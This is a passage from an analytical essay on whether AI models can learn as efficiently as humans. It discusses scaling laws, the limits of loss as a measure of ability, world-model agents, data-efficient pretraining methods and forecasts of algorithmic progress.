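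Some of the essay's own examples make brain size look less important. Chimpanzees have brains less than a third the size of a human's and sometimes seem competitive with people, and ravens do remarkably well with far smaller brains. Byrnes concedes that the view of the brain as a giant network is coherent, but he doesn't believe it, partly because the brain keeps learning throughout life and its circuits look nothing like the layers of a Transformer.

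### What loss leaves out

Patel's conclusion also assumes that loss is a sensible way to compare people with machines. A child's 200 million words come to about 270 million tokens. By the original formula, an infinitely large model trained on that much text would predict about as well as a model with 90 million parameters trained on 2.3 billion tokens. That second model is smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs.

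An adult can do far more than a model trained on as many words as the adult has heard. Yet *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, so people may not beat the formula on the one thing it measures. The essay suggests that people are instead better at predicting the tokens that matter. The word that follows "the butler then handed the inspector the" holds most of what a reader needs to know, but a model gets as much credit for predicting a comma.

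Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He thinks most advances in AI come from harnessing what a model learns by predicting text. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering.

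Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by comparing models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's combined measure of ability (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. Loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, though Kaplan still calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

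None of these scores measures how fast a model learns something new, so the Chinchilla law doesn't rule out a model that pretrains on trillions of tokens and then learns a new job from twenty examples. It only rules out reaching human-like efficiency by enlarging models until they can predict as well as today's from a childhood's worth of text.

### Practising in imagination

Cotra blamed slow learning on SGD, but researchers haven't found a much better replacement by studying the brain. The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation, the method networks use to work out how each parameter contributed to an error. Yet the learning rules neuroscientists have proposed in its place do no better on computers, and usually do worse. Leading laboratories still widely use Adam, a version of SGD that is more than a decade old, although Knoche says newer methods such as Muon have brought real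 improvements. Changing what the network trains on has produced better results.

A world model is a network that predicts what each of an agent's actions leads to. The agent first plays in the real environment for a while and records what happens. The network learns from those recordings, and the agent then practises on the network's predictions instead of in the real environment.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses its world model in two ways. Before each move, it samples a handful of possible actions, simulates where each leads, drops the weaker ones and uses its remaining simulations on the rest. It also re-evaluates old games with its improved model and trains on the results. The usual test allows 100,000 actions in each Atari game, about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median score across the games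 was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. A few extremely high scores pulled up the mean.

The agent still does badly at some long games in which rewards are rare. A person who sees a key expects a door somewhere, but the agent has to discover the connection by chance. Other researchers have helped agents with such games by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations, a crude form of curiosity.

Dreamer 4, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap (2025), learned a simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, then practised in the simulator instead of the real game. It was the first agent trained only on recordings to get diamonds, which takes a long chain of tool-making and digging. It got them in fewer than one game in a hundred, but it clearly beat earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

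The recordings amount to more than a year of full-time work, so Dreamer 4 is far from human efficiency. Its most useful result for the difficulty premise may be that the simulator still learned most of what actions do when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements. An AI company could perhaps do the same with years of cheap video of people at work and a much smaller set of detailed recordings.

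Byrnes objects to counting these systems as fast learners. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million. He adds that people have to stop paying attention to the world when they replay a memory or imagine a game of chess, so imagination uses up some of their 100,000 waking hours, whereas a machine gets simulated practice on top of its real experience. A commenter suggested that people might also run fast simulations unconsciously, which Byrnes found implausible.

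Byrnes also accepts that the technique is valuable to anyone with plenty of computing power and little data, such as a company whose AI has to learn from twenty mergers.

The harder problem is whether imaginary mergers would resemble real ones, because small errors in a world model add up. If each imagined step has a 99% chance of matching reality, a 100-step plan has a 37% chance of being right throughout. One remedy is to imagine in larger steps. Someone planning a move abroad thinks "find a flat" and "ship the furniture", not each phone call. A 12-step plan with equally reliable steps would be right throughout 89% of the time. The commenter who suggested unconscious simulations also thought the ability to imagine in larger steps was crucial to human learning, and had seen few world models in which it carries over to the agent's choices.

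Nobody has shown a world model general enough to train a language model for ordinary work. AI companies have had little reason to build one for programming, since running a program takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting its output with a model. Waymo and Tesla train their driving systems in world models, and Waymo's builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. But world models haven't been enough to let a machine learn to drive in 30 hours, even with two rich companies working on it.

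### Getting more from the same text

While the internet still offered new text, developers also had little reason to get more from each page. Training on a collection up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training once on a collection that many times as large. Both take the same amount of computing, and developers have usually preferred the new text.

In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues (2025) used links between documents that ordinary training ignores, such as the link between a newspaper report on a collapsed bridge and an engineer's article about the same kind of failure. They found such pairs, trained a model to write the second document from the first, and used it to write many new documents from the originals. In models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method improved question answering over repeating the original text, achieving up to 60% of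 the gain that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a stranger method, training a model on cellular automata before any text. These are grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Each sequence followed a different hidden rule, so the model had to work out the rule from the first few grids to predict the rest. After 160 million tokens of this warm-up, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as without it. A warm-up on web text helped less, even with ten times as many tokens.

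A speed-up of 1.5 times is small, but the exercise trains a model to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, which is close to the ability required under the necessity premise. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers. In-context learning depends heavily on these layers, which relate each token to others in the input. A useful next test would be whether models with this warm-up also learn new tasks from fewer examples, which loss doesn't measure.

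In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens, not far below the amount of language a child encounters, with unlimited computing power. A larger model trained repeatedly on the same text eventually began to memorise it. The researchers prevented this by making weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, about 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that these methods together could match the baseline with 5.2 times less data. A single model an eighth of the group's combined size could be trained to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging.

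They got a larger saving, 17.5 times, when they taught more mathematics to a model that had already finished pretraining, which is closer to an AI starting a job. But ordinary text covers mathematics well, so the model probably knew much of it already.

In March 2026, Q Labs, a new laboratory that works on learning from limited data, doubled the smaller saving with a group of models that learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from a billion. The models had 18 billion parameters in total, about 3,600 times as many as the usual rule of one parameter for every 20 tokens suggests.

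| Method | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text four times | Nearly as good as four times as much text | Four times the computing of one reading |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 60% of the gain from 20 times as much text | Training a second model and generating documents |
| Cellular automata first | Learns 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast | 160 million artificial tokens |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 5.2 times less data | Several large models, many readings |
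| The Q Labs group | 10 times less data | 18 billion parameters for 100 million tokens |

These savings can't simply be multiplied together, because several of the methods rely on repetition. Even a combined factor of 30 would still leave a 50,000-fold gap at about 1,700-fold. All the methods except the cellular automata also use more computing power to reduce the need for data, and Knoche expects most future gains to do the same. That is acceptable if real experience is the scarce resource, but it means that fast learning could stay too expensive for everyday jobs for some time after a laboratory demonstrates it.

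### Better algorithms or better data?

Kokotajlo thought researchers' failure so far was a reason to expect many more years of failure. Rapid progress in training methods since then would weaken that argument, and by the usual measure progress has been very fast. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter contains a guess that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50 times. The essay also gives a reason to doubt what such figures mean. At a tenfold gain each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is less than six years older and not very different in design.

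Part of the explanation is that some improvements become more valuable as models grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, when trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who switched to the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would seem to have a better algorithm every year without inventing anything. The other large gain of this kind was the Chinchilla correction. Before 2022, developers followed an earlier scaling law that led them to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that fixing this improved efficiency by ten times or more for the largest models.

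That correction saved computing power by using more text for each parameter, which made training less data-efficient. Likewise, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, does less arithmetic per token but doesn't necessarily need fewer tokens. So even if algorithms had improved tenfold every year, machines might not have got any closer to learning from little data.

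Better data explains the rest. Patel and Han tested this by training small models, pairing each year's published methods with every year's public text. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later collections drew on the whole web and used filters to keep the text most likely to improve a model.

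Patel and Han warn that their models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations. A large network can learn from almost any data, including poor data that would waste a small network's limited capacity. They also think better methods mattered mostly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't detect.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar figure by adding up known inventions. He credits mixture-of-experts with a factor of two or three, five other changes with less than 1.5 together, and everything else with perhaps two. These multiply to about nine since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself. That is about 30% a year, compared with 24% a year for Patel and Han's 3.7 times. Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but cost $73 to train, compared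 with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He could explain the 600-fold fall by combining cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning algorithms (5 times), running them more efficiently on the chips (2.5 times) and better text (8 times). He chose the factors to fit, and says he has no experience of training language models.

Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish gave some evidence for this, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were more capable than every earlier model.

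Kaplan and Patel may disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's claim mainly contrasts algorithmic progress with computing power, and researchers often count better data as algorithmic progress. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, which Patel would call data. Kaplan's statement shows that laboratories can improve models quickly without much larger training runs, but not that those models learn more from each example.

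### How the forecast of decades looks now

If learning algorithms keep improving by 30% a year, and all of that improvement goes into needing less data, closing a thousandfold gap would take 26 years. On that calculation, Kokotajlo's forecast looks about right, and perhaps optimistic.

There are two reasons to doubt that the past rate will continue. The first is that progress seems to have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code had fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times the earlier rate of 0.022. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape may partly be an artefact of the measurement. We also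 can't tell from a lower loss whether the models learned more from each token or trained on more and better ones.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that models at Anthropic were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. Its range for the speed-up was 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence. AI agents were still poor at inventing training methods in Epoch AI's test, but they may already be helping people invent them faster.

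The second reason is that a breakthrough need not follow any trend. One commenter on Knoche's essay compared fast learning today to the Transformer twenty years before its invention, in that the ingredients exist but there is no clear route from them to a leading model. The commenter added that once a working prototype exists, labs could scale it up within a year, as they did in 2025 with reinforcement learning on tasks that a verifier can score. The date of a breakthrough is therefore very uncertain, and it could still be late. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to close the gap.

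The history of failure that Kokotajlo relied on is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Before the mid-2020s, laboratories could nearly always improve their language models by collecting more text. Experiments that use more computing power to make up for less data are mostly from 2025 and 2026. A few small teams almost immediately found ways to use five to ten times less data, though those may have been the easy savings.

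Taken literally, the forecast has already failed for some tasks, because in 2026 the best models learned unfamiliar games from about as little play as people need. They did this by learning in context, the ability Cotra had hoped ordinary training would produce, while their parameters still learn slowly. The forecast depended on nobody finding a way around slow training, and within six years somebody had found one for short tasks with quick feedback. It could still prove true for jobs whose lessons come over years.
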